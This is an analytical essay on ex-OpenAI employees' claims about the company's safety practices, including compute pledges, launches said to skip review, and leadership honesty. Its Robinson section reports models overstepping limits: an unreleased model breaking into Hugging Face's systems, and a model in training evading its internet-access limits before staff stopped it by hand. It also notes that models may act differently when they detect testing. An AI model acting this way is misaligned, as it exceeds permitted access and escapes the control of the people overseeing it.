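Integration also suits some kinds of safety work better than others. People who test or monitor models benefit from working closely with the engineers, because they study something that already exists. OpenAI set up Superalignment to prepare for systems that did not yet exist, and described it as an addition to the work of making ChatGPT safe. A group building the next model has little reason to spend chips on that problem, and a researcher who joins the group will probably end up working on faults in the current model. OpenAI could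 then keep employing every safety researcher and still lose most of its long-term research.

Outside funding cannot easily replace that research. In the same February post, OpenAI announced a $7.5 million grant for independent alignment work, but acknowledged that outsiders often struggle to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of compute, which is the kind of work the 20 percent was for.

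A central committee could make up for some of what a scattered organisation loses. In 2025 OpenAI gave responsibility for all safety governance to its Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee whose chair was to rotate every year. The framework OpenAI published that April did not name the members. Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired the committee in 2025, left the company in July 2026. One former employee told Obsolete that even from the inside, "I could never really tell what we had promised", or whether anyone had done it. A committee would help with that only if staff knew who was on it and what it was tracking.

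### Figures that would test the claims

To show whether it kept the pledge, OpenAI would have to disclose the total compute on which the 20 percent was based, how it counted that share, and how much compute went to aligning superintelligence in each quarter since July 2023, whichever team used it. It could also publish how often it granted flex requests from alignment researchers and from everyone else. A much lower rate for alignment researchers would suggest that executives gave safety a lower priority, while similar rates would point to a general shortage.

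The argument for integration depends more on what people did after they moved. The case for dissolving the team would look much stronger if most of Superalignment's members were still working on superintelligence a year later, with at least as much compute as before. If most had left the company or moved to product work, OpenAI had in effect ended the programme.

The best public estimate of safety staffing at OpenAI comes from Kokotajlo, who said in Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) that the number of people working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16. OpenAI's total workforce grew by nearly 1,000, to 1,700, over roughly the same period, according to Obsolete. Kokotajlo had already left OpenAI when he made the estimate, and a headcount does not show what the remaining researchers were doing or how many chips they had.

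OpenAI does publish figures of this kind when it chooses to. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that the company said in August that its new system for monitoring its riskiest work adds about 20 percent to the compute needed for whatever it covers. OpenAI said it would not pass the cost on to customers. This figure is unrelated to the 20 percent pledged in 2023. If the system covered a tenth of OpenAI's compute, it would add only 2 percent to the total. The system also monitors models that OpenAI has already built or is training, whereas the 2023 pledge was for research on how to align their far more capable successors.

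## The claim that launches were rushed past safety review

Several people who worked at OpenAI have complained that the company, or its partner Microsoft, skipped a safety review or left too little time for one before a launch. These complaints are easier to check than Leike's because most of them concern a particular model and decision. The evidence is uneven, though, and in the only dispute where a participant testified under oath, she said the model did get its safety review.

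### What a release review does

Before a launch, testers ask the model for help with tasks such as breaking into computers or making a biological weapon, and they try to trick it into breaking its rules. Developers then add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, and the testers check whether the safeguards work. OpenAI publishes results in a safety report called a system card.

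Testers need the version that the company will release, because further training can change how a model behaves. If engineers hand it over a few days before a fixed launch date, there may be time to run the standard tests but not to investigate a strange result, let alone fix a fault.

Someone then has to decide whether the results are good enough. OpenAI had described two bodies with different powers by August 2024, when the Office of Senator Warren (2024) asked about its safety reviews in a letter to Altman. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations before a release. The Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft, would "approve decisions to deploy models above a certain capability threshold". Executives can reject the group's recommendations, but a launch that needs the board's approval should not happen without it. A joint board made sense because Microsoft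 put OpenAI's models into its own products, and a committee inside OpenAI could not easily have stopped a Microsoft launch.

Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, asked Altman what the threshold was, how the board made decisions and when anyone could overrule them. The threshold mattered because a vague one lets managers argue that a particular model does not need approval. OpenAI had already had an internal dispute of this kind over GPT-4 Turbo.

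### The GPT-4 test in India

In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India, using an early, unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that the Deployment Safety Board had not approved. The Office of Senator Warren, relying on a June 2024 report in *The New York Times*, wrote that Microsoft first denied the test, then admitted it after a former OpenAI employee spoke out and the press reported the story. Microsoft's admission makes this the best-supported case of a missed approval.

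OpenAI's share of the blame is less clear. Microsoft ran the test, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's own managers rushed anything. But OpenAI had supplied the model and shared responsibility for the Deployment Safety Board. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarises an article in *The Atlantic* about the months before OpenAI's directors fired Altman in November 2023. The directors had found that he "had not been forthcoming with them" about several matters, including a breach of the safety board's protocols. That breach may have been the India test.

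The test was low-risk. Early GPT-4 was much weaker than today's models, and OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public in March 2023. The board might well have approved the test if asked. The objection is that a company that skips approval when little is at stake gets used to doing so, and its staff learn that they can ignore the board. It is reasonable to exempt a small trial of a weak model from full review, but the rules should contain that exemption beforehand, so that the people who want to launch don't decide for themselves whether the rules apply to them.

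### Whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4, in November 2023. The dispute over its safety review came up in court in May 2026, in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning the company's charitable mission. The jury watched recorded sworn testimony by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer.

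Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal team had decided a new model did not need to go to the Deployment Safety Board. When asked whether he had told the truth, she said "No". She had checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's top lawyer, whose account did not match Altman's, so she made sure the model went through the board anyway. The website AI Directory, which summarised The Verge's report of her testimony, includes no reply from Altman or OpenAI.

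Murati knew firsthand what each man had told her, but not what the lawyers had told Altman. Altman might have misunderstood them, although she evidently did not think so. Someone could also argue that, if approval depends on how capable a model is, a cheaper version of a model already on sale does not need approval again. But a new version can behave in ways the old one did not, and the review is meant to detect such changes.

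Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further, arguing to the jury that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. AI Directory does not name the model that Murati was discussing, but this appears to be the same episode. By her account, Altman gave her a false reason for skipping the review, but the review took place anyway. She was a participant testifying under oath, whereas Molo was arguing a case.

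Molo described his version of events to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour as an expert on non-profit governance. Schizer testified on the same day as Rosie Campbell, the former OpenAI safety researcher. Assuming Molo's account was accurate, he said, a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, because safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission. Similarly, a good outcome in the India test does not excuse skipping a review, because whoever skipped it could not have known the outcome in advance.

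In Murati's account, the review went ahead only because a senior executive doubted what the chief executive had told her and checked. A more junior employee might not have dared to check, or might have been unable to insist on the review.

### GPT-4o and its deadline

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, four days before Leike's thread. In July, *The Washington Post* reported employees' complaints that the company had tested the model too quickly. In August, Senator Warren's office cited one employee's warning that OpenAI had rushed the model through a "compressed" safety timeline. A former employee also described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates, but seems to have meant product launches in general.

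A short timetable is harder for outsiders to judge than a missing approval, because testers who work long hours may still run every planned test. The complaint would be much more serious if testers had dropped a test, or had found something worrying and had no time to investigate it, but Warren did not allege either. To settle the matter, OpenAI would have to publish the date testers received the final model, the tests they planned and the tests they finished.

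Warren asked for a "detailed accounting" of every time an OpenAI product had bypassed safety protocols. She also observed that OpenAI's employees seemed to have raised their concerns publicly only after a product was released, when a warning could no longer delay it.

In their reply to Leike, Altman and Brockman promised to delay a model if it did not meet their safety bar. That promise means little unless testers have time to discover that a model falls short. But more time would not solve every problem, since OpenAI launched the flattering GPT-4o update even though some testers were uneasy about it.

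### Kalinowski and the Pentagon agreement

Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics and hardware at OpenAI, made much the same complaint about a contract. She resigned in March 2026, after the company announced an agreement to make its AI available inside the US Defense Department's secure computer systems. In posts quoted in NPR's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026), she accepted that AI had an important role in national security. But she wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight, and weapons that kill without human authorisation, were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". She thought OpenAI had announced the deal before properly defining the limits.

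Kalinowski said she had "deep respect for Sam and the team" and was objecting to the process. OpenAI replied that the agreement made its red lines clear: no domestic surveillance and no autonomous weapons. That reply explained what the limits were, but her complaint was about when and how carefully the company had set them. It is plausible that OpenAI hurried. Anthropic had refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons and was clashing with defence officials, and federal agencies had turned to OpenAI and Google.

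Her account is useful partly because, unlike a safety researcher's, her job did not include asking for more time before a launch. Still, her account concerns a single decision, and NPR does not report what deliberation took place before the announcement.

### Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson oversaw OpenAI's safety reports and helped draft its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling catastrophic risks. On 10 September 2026 he was still advertising for an editor to work on safety transparency, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*. On 3 October *The Atlantic* published his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

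Robinson agreed with other departing employees that AI companies were not nearly careful enough. But he thought the problem was more fundamental than particular rules or laws, according to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿. He argued that Silicon Valley had succeeded through extreme confidence, but that a dangerous technology calls for humility.

Robinson starts from iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for learning from releases, which Altman and Brockman had defended in reply to Leike. He accepted that OpenAI had thrived this way, but wrote that the method "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He argued that these failures grow as the systems become more capable, and that sooner or later one may be too big to recover from.

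To show that others shared his fear, Robinson cited Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had joined the OpenAI Foundation's board that September. Christiano had written of a real risk that AI would cause a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future. If so, Robinson argued, companies must get things nearly right the first time and cannot count on a few heroic individuals to fix things afterwards. "The time for trial and error is over," Robinson wrote, and Reuters quoted the line in its headline, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

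Robinson's main examples were recent. That summer an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone at OpenAI knowing. After OpenAI strengthened its controls, a model in training got around the limits on its internet access. According to 新智元, the monitoring system alerted staff but failed to shut the model down automatically, and two and a half hours passed before someone stopped the training by hand. Anthropic had also admitted that a configuration error had switched off some of its safeguards.

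Robinson wrote that such mistakes were typical because of "the speed and flexibility with which people operate", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. But he described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who tried to make good choices.

Some readers dismissed the essay because of Robinson's money. According to 爱范儿, many of the 146 comments on the technology forum Hacker News questioned Robinson himself, and people elsewhere argued that anyone who quits an AI company for reasons of conscience should disclose how much stock they hold. That is a fair question about motive, but it has little bearing on the incidents, since OpenAI itself had reported that its monitoring failed to stop the model.

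### Learning from nuclear plants

Robinson wanted frontier labs to run more like nuclear plants or busy airports. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, quotes his call for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". Despite the headline, Robinson wrote mainly about how the companies work, though he thought the pressure to change would have to come from outside them.

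Part of the case for layered safeguards is arithmetic. Suppose a lab has three safeguards, and each fails once in every 100 dangerous situations. If the failures are independent, all three fail together only once in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). But if one wrong setting can disable all three, they could fail together in close to one in 100 situations. Extra layers help most when they fail for different reasons. In OpenAI's second incident, the limits on internet access and the automatic shutdown both failed, and the third layer was the staff, who eventually stopped the training.

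Robinson also thought OpenAI lacked people who knew how to build such systems. As far as he knew, he never met a colleague there with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe, running reactors or managing risk in the financial system. Hiring people with that experience would be one of the easier changes and would not require a new law or an agreement with rival companies.

The comparison with nuclear power has limits. Engineers can calculate how a reactor overheats, so they know what their backups must handle. Nobody has an equivalent theory of how an AI system goes wrong, and a model may behave well in a test because it detects that it is being tested. Robinson acknowledged this and wanted a new science of alignment before anyone builds much stronger models.

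Aviation and nuclear power also learned a great deal from accidents. Their engineers still do, but they try to keep each failure small and investigate it thoroughly. Robinson's slogan goes too far if it means that labs should stop learning from use. It is much more convincing as a rule about irreversible failures.

His examples also extend the complaint about rushed launches to earlier stages of development. OpenAI had not released the model that broke into Hugging Face, and the other model was still in training. A review just before launch would have come too late to prevent either incident. To act on his argument, a lab would have to review its safeguards before training a powerful model or testing it on systems with a route to the internet.

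### OpenAI's reply and the Astra launch

OpenAI's spokesperson told Reuters that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". A few weeks earlier, Altman had similarly argued in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves.

In the week of Robinson's essay, OpenAI shelved the launch of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it had failed the company's own safety tests, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026). The decision shows that a safety test at OpenAI can stop a release, and because holding back a launch costs money, it is better evidence against the claim of rushed launches than a spokesperson's assurance. However, the summer's incidents had already put the company under scrutiny,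 and releasing a model that had just failed its tests would have been unusually damaging. OpenAI may also have given up little, since *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (KFBK News Radio, 2026) describes the decision as a delay.

The Astra decision counts against the idea that OpenAI ignores its safety tests. It is a weaker answer to Robinson, who thought the company depended too much on catching problems late, because OpenAI had already built the model when it decided not to launch it. How well it answers him depends partly on when the testers first saw trouble. If they saw it months before the planned launch and managers adjusted the schedule, OpenAI was already doing some of the slow planning he wanted. If they saw it only in the last few days, the final check worked, but the earlier ones had missed the problem.

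## The claim that leaders could not be trusted

Murati doubted what Altman told her, and several other people who left OpenAI in 2024 said they had stopped trusting its leaders. Some accused Altman of lying, some said he resisted supervision by the board, and others doubted that OpenAI would act responsibly once AGI was near.

Each complaint needs different evidence. Proving a lie requires showing that the speaker knew the statement was false. A chief executive can resist oversight without lying, by not telling the directors what the company is doing. The doubt about AGI is a prediction, and it can apply even to an honest person, who may mean every promise and still break one when a rival is about to get ahead.

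Most of the safety researchers who resigned made the prediction or complained about weak procedures. The accusations of lying came largely from executives and directors.

| Person | Role at OpenAI | Safety researcher? | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher | Yes | OpenAI would not act responsibly around AGI |
| Gretchen Krueger | Policy researcher | Yes | Decision-making and accountability were poor |
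| Richard Ngo | Governance researcher | Yes | It had become harder to trust that his work would do good |
| Todor Markov | Researcher | Yes | Altman lied to employees |
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder, chief scientist and director | From July 2023, as co-leader of Superalignment | Altman lied and set executives against one another |
| Mira Murati | Chief technology officer | No | Altman told different people opposite things |
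| Helen Toner | Outside director | No | Altman was not candid and resisted oversight |
| Tasha McCauley | Outside director | No | Altman lied and resisted oversight |

### What the safety researchers wrote

Kokotajlo gave his reason in one sentence on his page on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who worry about AI. He wrote that he had quit OpenAI after "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo*. He named nobody and did not say that anyone had lied to him.

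Kokotajlo was a little more specific in August 2024, when he co-signed a letter to Gavin Newsom, the governor of California. The signers said they had resigned because they "lost trust" that OpenAI would develop its technology safely, honestly and responsibly, according to The Decoder. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a state bill to regulate the risks of advanced AI, and the signers called this a betrayal of the company's original plan to study the long-term risks of AGI so that governments could write good laws. Kokotajlo said he was disappointed but not surprised.

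Nobody can check Kokotajlo's prediction until AGI is close, but how a company acts when safety conflicts with its other interests is some evidence. OpenAI's opposition to the bill only weakly supports his prediction, since the company said it preferred federal rules and many people with no stake in the matter also disliked the bill. Its decision in 2026 to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence against the prediction. Neither choice was as hard as stopping work on AGI with a competitor close behind, which is the situation Kokotajlo had in mind.

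Krueger resigned on 14 May 2024, a few hours before she heard that Sutskever and Leike were leaving. In a thread quoted by Business Insider, she wrote that she shared their concerns but had decided independently. She wanted OpenAI to improve how it made and documented decisions and enforced its own policies. She also asked for more accountability and transparency, more care in how the company used its own technology, and more work on the harm AI might do to equality, rights and the environment.

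Most of that list is about procedures. A company with honest leaders can still keep poor records or fail to enforce its policies, and better management could fix both. Fortune (2024) also understood her to suggest that OpenAI was sowing divisions among its teams. That would be a more personal charge, close to one Sutskever had already made in private. She gave no examples in the thread, so it is hard to judge how serious the failings were.

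Ngo, who left in November 2024, was milder still. Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* quotes his message to colleagues, in which he said he had "a lot of unanswered questions about the events of the last twelve months", which had made it harder to trust that his work there would benefit the world in the long term. He did not say which events he meant, but that period began around the time the board fired Altman. According to DatacenterDynamics, he also wrote that he had "really enjoyed" his time at the company and that there was "no single main driver of my decision".

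Ngo had come to doubt whether his own job did any good. He described OpenAI's mission as making AGI go well. He thought the company was on track to make AGI, but he had found it much harder than he expected to help it go well. A researcher could reach that conclusion even if the company's managers had never misled him.

### Sutskever's memo

In the autumn of 2023 Sutskever made a much harsher case in private, in a 52-page memo to OpenAI's independent directors, who had asked him for evidence about Altman. The memo began by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", and of undermining his executives and pitting them against one another. Sutskever wanted the board to fire Altman. He described all this under oath in a pretrial deposition on 1 October 2025, and confirmed the main points to the jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit on 11 May 2026.

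Accounts differ on how long Sutskever prepared for Altman's removal. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) says about a year, while *‘Are you completely trustworthy?’*, by Gold, Delouya and Eadicicco, says months. In the deposition, Sutskever said only that he had been considering it for at least a year, and that it had not been feasible while most of the directors were friendly with Altman.

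The memo was mostly about management, although some people in AI imagined a frightening technical discovery after the firing, when "What did Ilya see?" became a common refrain (Fortune, 2024). In one episode that Sutskever experienced himself, Altman told him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run.

Most of the rest came from Murati, who had supplied most or all of the screenshots. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, questioned Sutskever about this in the deposition. The memo accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review, but Sutskever had never spoken to Jason Kwon, the lawyer whose opinion was in dispute. He also did not know whether the model had gone through the review. According to Murati, it had. Sutskever had also written that Y Combinator, the start-up incubator Altman once ran, had pushed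 Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this, relaying a conversation with another executive, and he had not checked with that executive.

When asked why he had not talked to the people named in the memo, Sutskever said it had not occurred to him. He said he had since learned how important firsthand knowledge is in such matters, though he had not learned any facts that changed his view of the GPT-4 Turbo episode.

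The case against Altman has fewer independent sources than witnesses. Murati, Sutskever and two directors all testified that Altman had been dishonest, but the directors relied partly on a memo that relied heavily on Murati. Her own evidence is much stronger because it is firsthand. "My concern was about Sam saying one thing to one person," she testified, "and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). That is a serious complaint about a chief executive, but a manager could earn it by agreeing with whoever is in the room to avoid conflict, without planning to deceive anyone.

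Sutskever had little reason to exaggerate in court. He still owned a stake in OpenAI that had grown more valuable since he left, and he thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. But the memo explains why he wanted Altman gone in November 2023, not why he resigned six months later.

Sutskever and Murati also doubted that Altman should lead the development of AGI. Murati told staff in 2023 that she was not "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI", and Sutskever said Altman should not have "the finger on the button", according to an article by Karen Hao cited in Fortune (2025). By 2025 Sutskever sounded less sure that anyone better would get the job. He said in the deposition that whoever ended up in charge of AGI would most likely be very good at handling power, and that choosing among such people would be a lot like choosing between politicians.

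### What the directors said

Toner and McCauley voted to remove Altman and left the board when he came back. Neither had worked on safety at OpenAI. Toner studied AI policy at Georgetown University, and McCauley was a technology entrepreneur who had joined the board in 2018.

In the thread announcing her resignation, Toner (2023) wrote that the decision to fire Altman had been about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company", not about slowing down OpenAI's work. This contradicts a popular account that cautious directors fired him to stop a dangerous project.

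In video shown to the jury at the trial, Toner said there was "no one single cause". Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that the directors had seen a pattern in Altman's behaviour involving his honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. One of Toner's examples was the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which the directors learned about from social media. According to the Daily Journal, she said she was used to the board not being told things.

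No one had to lie for OpenAI's directors to learn of ChatGPT's release at the same time as the public. OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as an early trial, and many boards do not approve individual products. But these directors ran a charity meant to ensure that AGI benefited humanity, and they could hardly do that without hearing about major releases beforehand.

McCauley made the same point more fully in her video testimony, which the jury saw on 7 May 2026. She had been "cautiously optimistic" about OpenAI's non-profit structure because it could resist pressure from investors, but it worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed. She said the directors had "buckets of concerns" about Altman, which Piedmont Exedra lists as lies, resistance to oversight, and worries that senior leaders had raised. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said.

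Lying to a board can also be a way of resisting its oversight, because directors who work elsewhere most of the week know little beyond what the chief executive tells them. If they start to doubt him, they need to verify his reports on every product and contract, and OpenAI's board had no staff to do that. A director might therefore decide to replace a chief executive over several small deceptions, even if none would justify it alone.

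McCauley also spoke of a "toxic culture" in which other people copied Altman's dishonesty. This claim is weaker evidence because she was repeating what others had told the board.

Sutskever also criticized his allies, testifying that the board had rushed the removal because it was inexperienced. He had thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for Toner to publish an October 2023 article praising Anthropic, and at one point he supported asking her to leave the board.

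### Markov's declaration

Fortune counted Todor Markov among the AGI safety staff who had left OpenAI by August 2024, and he then went to work for Anthropic. In April 2025 he and 11 other former employees asked to submit a brief in Musk's lawsuit. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, reports that most of them had worked on safety or policy and that the group included Kokotajlo, Krueger and Ngo. In a separate three-page declaration, Markov called Altman "a person of low integrity".

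Altman had denied knowing about the agreements that stopped departing staff from criticising the company, but documents with his signature later surfaced. Markov concluded from this that Altman was probably lying about other important matters too, including OpenAI's charter, in which the company had promised to put safety first and avoid a dangerous race. Markov called the charter a "smoke screen" to attract and keep idealistic staff.

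The second accusation needs more support than the first. Someone who misleads employees about a contract may still want AGI to be safe, and the people who wrote the charter in 2018 may have meant it and later abandoned it under financial and competitive pressure. Markov would need evidence from those early years to show that OpenAI used the charter as a facade "all along", as he wrote.

The brief does show that the promises influenced people's careers. Some of the former employees said they had turned down offers from Google and Anthropic because they believed non-profit oversight would keep OpenAI ethical, The Decoder reported. They could not sue to enforce the charter, so once they stopped trusting the people who interpreted it, they lost much of their reason for choosing OpenAI.

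Markov told Goldman that much of his savings was in OpenAI shares and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. He also worked for a competitor, so he had interests on both sides. OpenAI did not comment on what he said about Altman, but said "our nonprofit isn't going anywhere". The judge refused to accept the brief because it made factual claims and did not help with the legal questions she had to decide at that stage.

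### What Anthropic's founders have said

The first well-known people to leave OpenAI over its direction were Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela, its vice-president of safety and policy. They left in 2020, before any of these researchers did, and started Anthropic the next year with five other former OpenAI leaders.

Dario Amodei's public explanation has become more personal over time. In November 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that his group had disagreed with OpenAI about how to sell AI, and that he thought it was more productive to pursue their own vision with people they trusted than to keep arguing with someone else's. He denied that they had left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or because they opposed selling AI at all. He had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself. In 2025 he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that a company's leaders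 must be trustworthy and sincere, and that anyone working for a dishonest leader is only contributing to something bad.

These accounts are compatible, since people who leave to build a company with colleagues they trust usually trust their current bosses less. But the first describes a disagreement that honest people could have, while the second is about the leaders' character. By 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI were competing for customers and staff, which gave Amodei a reason to emphasise character.

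Sutskever remembered the dispute as partly a struggle for control. He said in his deposition that Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Greg Brockman fired. In the memo he criticised Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions, and he told the lawyers that Altman should have rejected them outright. He admitted that he did not know the conditions precisely, and he had been on the other side of the dispute. Still, his account suggests that principle may not have been the only reason the safety-minded people left. He also testified that a day or two after the board fired Altman, its members discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He did not know which side had suggested it.

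### The case for Altman

In November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back, and he returned within five days. The signers worked for him, and many knew the company better than Toner or McCauley did.

But some employees may have signed the letter without believing Altman was honest. Sutskever signed it days after voting to fire him, and testified that he signed to save the company from destruction. The employees had not seen Sutskever's memo, and the board had explained little beyond saying that Altman was not consistently candid. Many also owned shares that might have become worthless. They had reason to distrust the directors, too. Sutskever recalled that when executives warned that OpenAI would collapse without Altman, Toner answered that its collapse could be consistent with its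 mission.

A new board then hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, in March 2024. The firm concluded that the relationship between Altman and the old board had broken down, and that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the firing. It found that the old board had been within its rights to remove Altman, but that his conduct did not require it. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, the directors who oversaw the review, but had been too far removed from it to judge its integrity.

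According to both the summary and Toner, the board did not fire Altman to slow OpenAI down. The summary does not resolve whether he lied, because a chief executive can mislead his board without doing anything that obliges it to dismiss him. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the full report.

When Altman testified on 12 May 2026, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, opened his cross-examination by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy. Altman said "I believe so", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). He denied that the board had fired him for lying and blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, in testimony quoted by Gold and colleagues, and he called the firing an "incredible betrayal".

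That defence is plausible for some of the complaints. OpenAI was growing fast, and a busy executive can forget to brief a director or give two colleagues different impressions of the same plan. The defence is weaker for the GPT-4 Turbo episode, which concerned one specific decision.

Molo also asked about Altman's 2023 Senate testimony, in which Altman said he had no equity in OpenAI and did not mention an indirect interest. Altman confirmed in court that he held one through Y Combinator. His statement to the Senate may have been true of shares he owned directly, but it left out something the senators would probably have wanted to know. Much of the criticism of Altman is about answers like this, which could mislead people whether or not they count as lies.

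The trial was an awkward place to judge whether OpenAI's leaders could be trusted, because Musk runs a rival AI company and his lawyers wanted the jury to hear the worst about Altman. Murati said that Musk, too, had created chaos among OpenAI's executives. Goldman (2026) explained in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury rejected Musk's claims after only two hours because he had sued too late. The jury therefore never ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

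### Why trust matters more when promises are voluntary

When researchers left OpenAI in 2024, no outside inspector could check and enforce most of its safety commitments. This made trust in its leaders more important than it is at an airline, where inspectors can check a plane and ground it. For example, an outsider who wanted to know whether OpenAI had kept its pledge of compute for Superalignment had to ask the company.

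The non-profit board was meant to solve this problem. It answered to no shareholders and could fire the chief executive. It fired Altman in November 2023, but he was reinstated within five days. He later testified that he had been willing to return only if the old board left and OpenAI appointed a stable new one that "would work with me". That was reasonable after such a week, but it meant that he had helped to set the terms of his own supervision. By the time of the trial he was chief executive of both the for-profit company and the foundation that oversees it. When Molo asked whether he would fire himself if he stepped out of line, Altman eventually said he had "no present intent of doing so".

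Toner and McCauley argued more broadly in *The Economist* in May 2024 that OpenAI's experiment in governing itself had shown that companies need outside regulation, according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024). If they are right, replacing Altman with someone more candid would not have been enough, because a successor would have faced the same investors and rivals and would also have controlled what the board knew.

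Some of these promises now have legal force. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but a narrower California law took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it, and it penalises misleading statements about those risks. But companies write their own plans, and officials may not learn that a company has broken its plan unless the company or someone who works there tells them.

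## The claim that public statements did not match internal practice

Three former employees have accused OpenAI of telling the public things its own staff knew to be untrue, incomplete or unproven. This complaint is narrower than a charge that OpenAI was unsafe. A company can do dangerous work and describe it honestly, or exaggerate how well it has tested a fairly safe product. Openly changing a policy, as Anthropic has done with its safety policy, is also different, because outsiders can see the change and object.

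In their August 2024 letter to Altman, Senator Warren and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan complained in general terms of a "discrepancy between your public comments and reports of OpenAI's actions", according to The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI’s safety record* (2024). The former employees were more specific. Miles Brundage and Steven Adler were commenting on things OpenAI published months after they resigned, so these complaints cannot explain why they left. Only Tom Cunningham, an economist, reportedly quit over the problem he described.

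The table lists the three complaints in order of how easily a reader can check them, starting with the easiest.

| Case | OpenAI's public position | The former employee's objection | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (Brundage) | Its caution in 2019 belonged to an outdated view of AGI | The caution was an early form of today's policy | The order of events and OpenAI's wording, but not what its staff believed in 2019 |
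| Mental health and erotica (Adler) | It had mitigated the serious problems and could relax its rules | It had not shown the evidence | How released models behave, but not real users' conversations |
| Economic research (Cunningham) | It publishes research on AI's economic effects | The research was turning into advocacy | The studies it published, but not any it held back |

### Brundage and the history of GPT-2

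OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, in February 2019. GPT-2 could write a few coherent paragraphs before it stopped making sense. The company feared misuse, so it held back the full model and gave some news outlets a limited demonstration. It later released part of the model, then all of it months after that.

In March 2025 OpenAI retold this story in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company said it had once expected AGI to arrive in a single leap but now expected a series of gradually more useful systems. Under the old view, developers prepared for the leap by treating existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and OpenAI gave GPT-2 as its example. The new view favours iterative deployment, or learning from releases, an approach Robinson later criticised.

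Brundage, who had been closely involved in the discussions about GPT-2, objected that OpenAI had wrongly separated the model's launch from iterative deployment. He wrote on X that the launch was "100% consistent" with that approach because the company had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that none of the caution depended on expecting a sudden leap.

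Brundage worried about the lesson OpenAI's staff might draw from this. If the company remembers its caution in 2019 as a mistake, people who want to delay a model may have to prove that the danger is imminent, and without that proof the company would "just keep shipping". His fear is reasonable, although the same document includes a sentence in favor of acting early: "The best time to act is before risks fully materialize." Brundage also praised most of the document.

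Readers can check the sequence of releases because OpenAI's 2019 announcements are still public. Motives are harder to establish. Brundage can describe his own reasons and what he heard in meetings, but some of his colleagues may have been cautious for the reason OpenAI gave.

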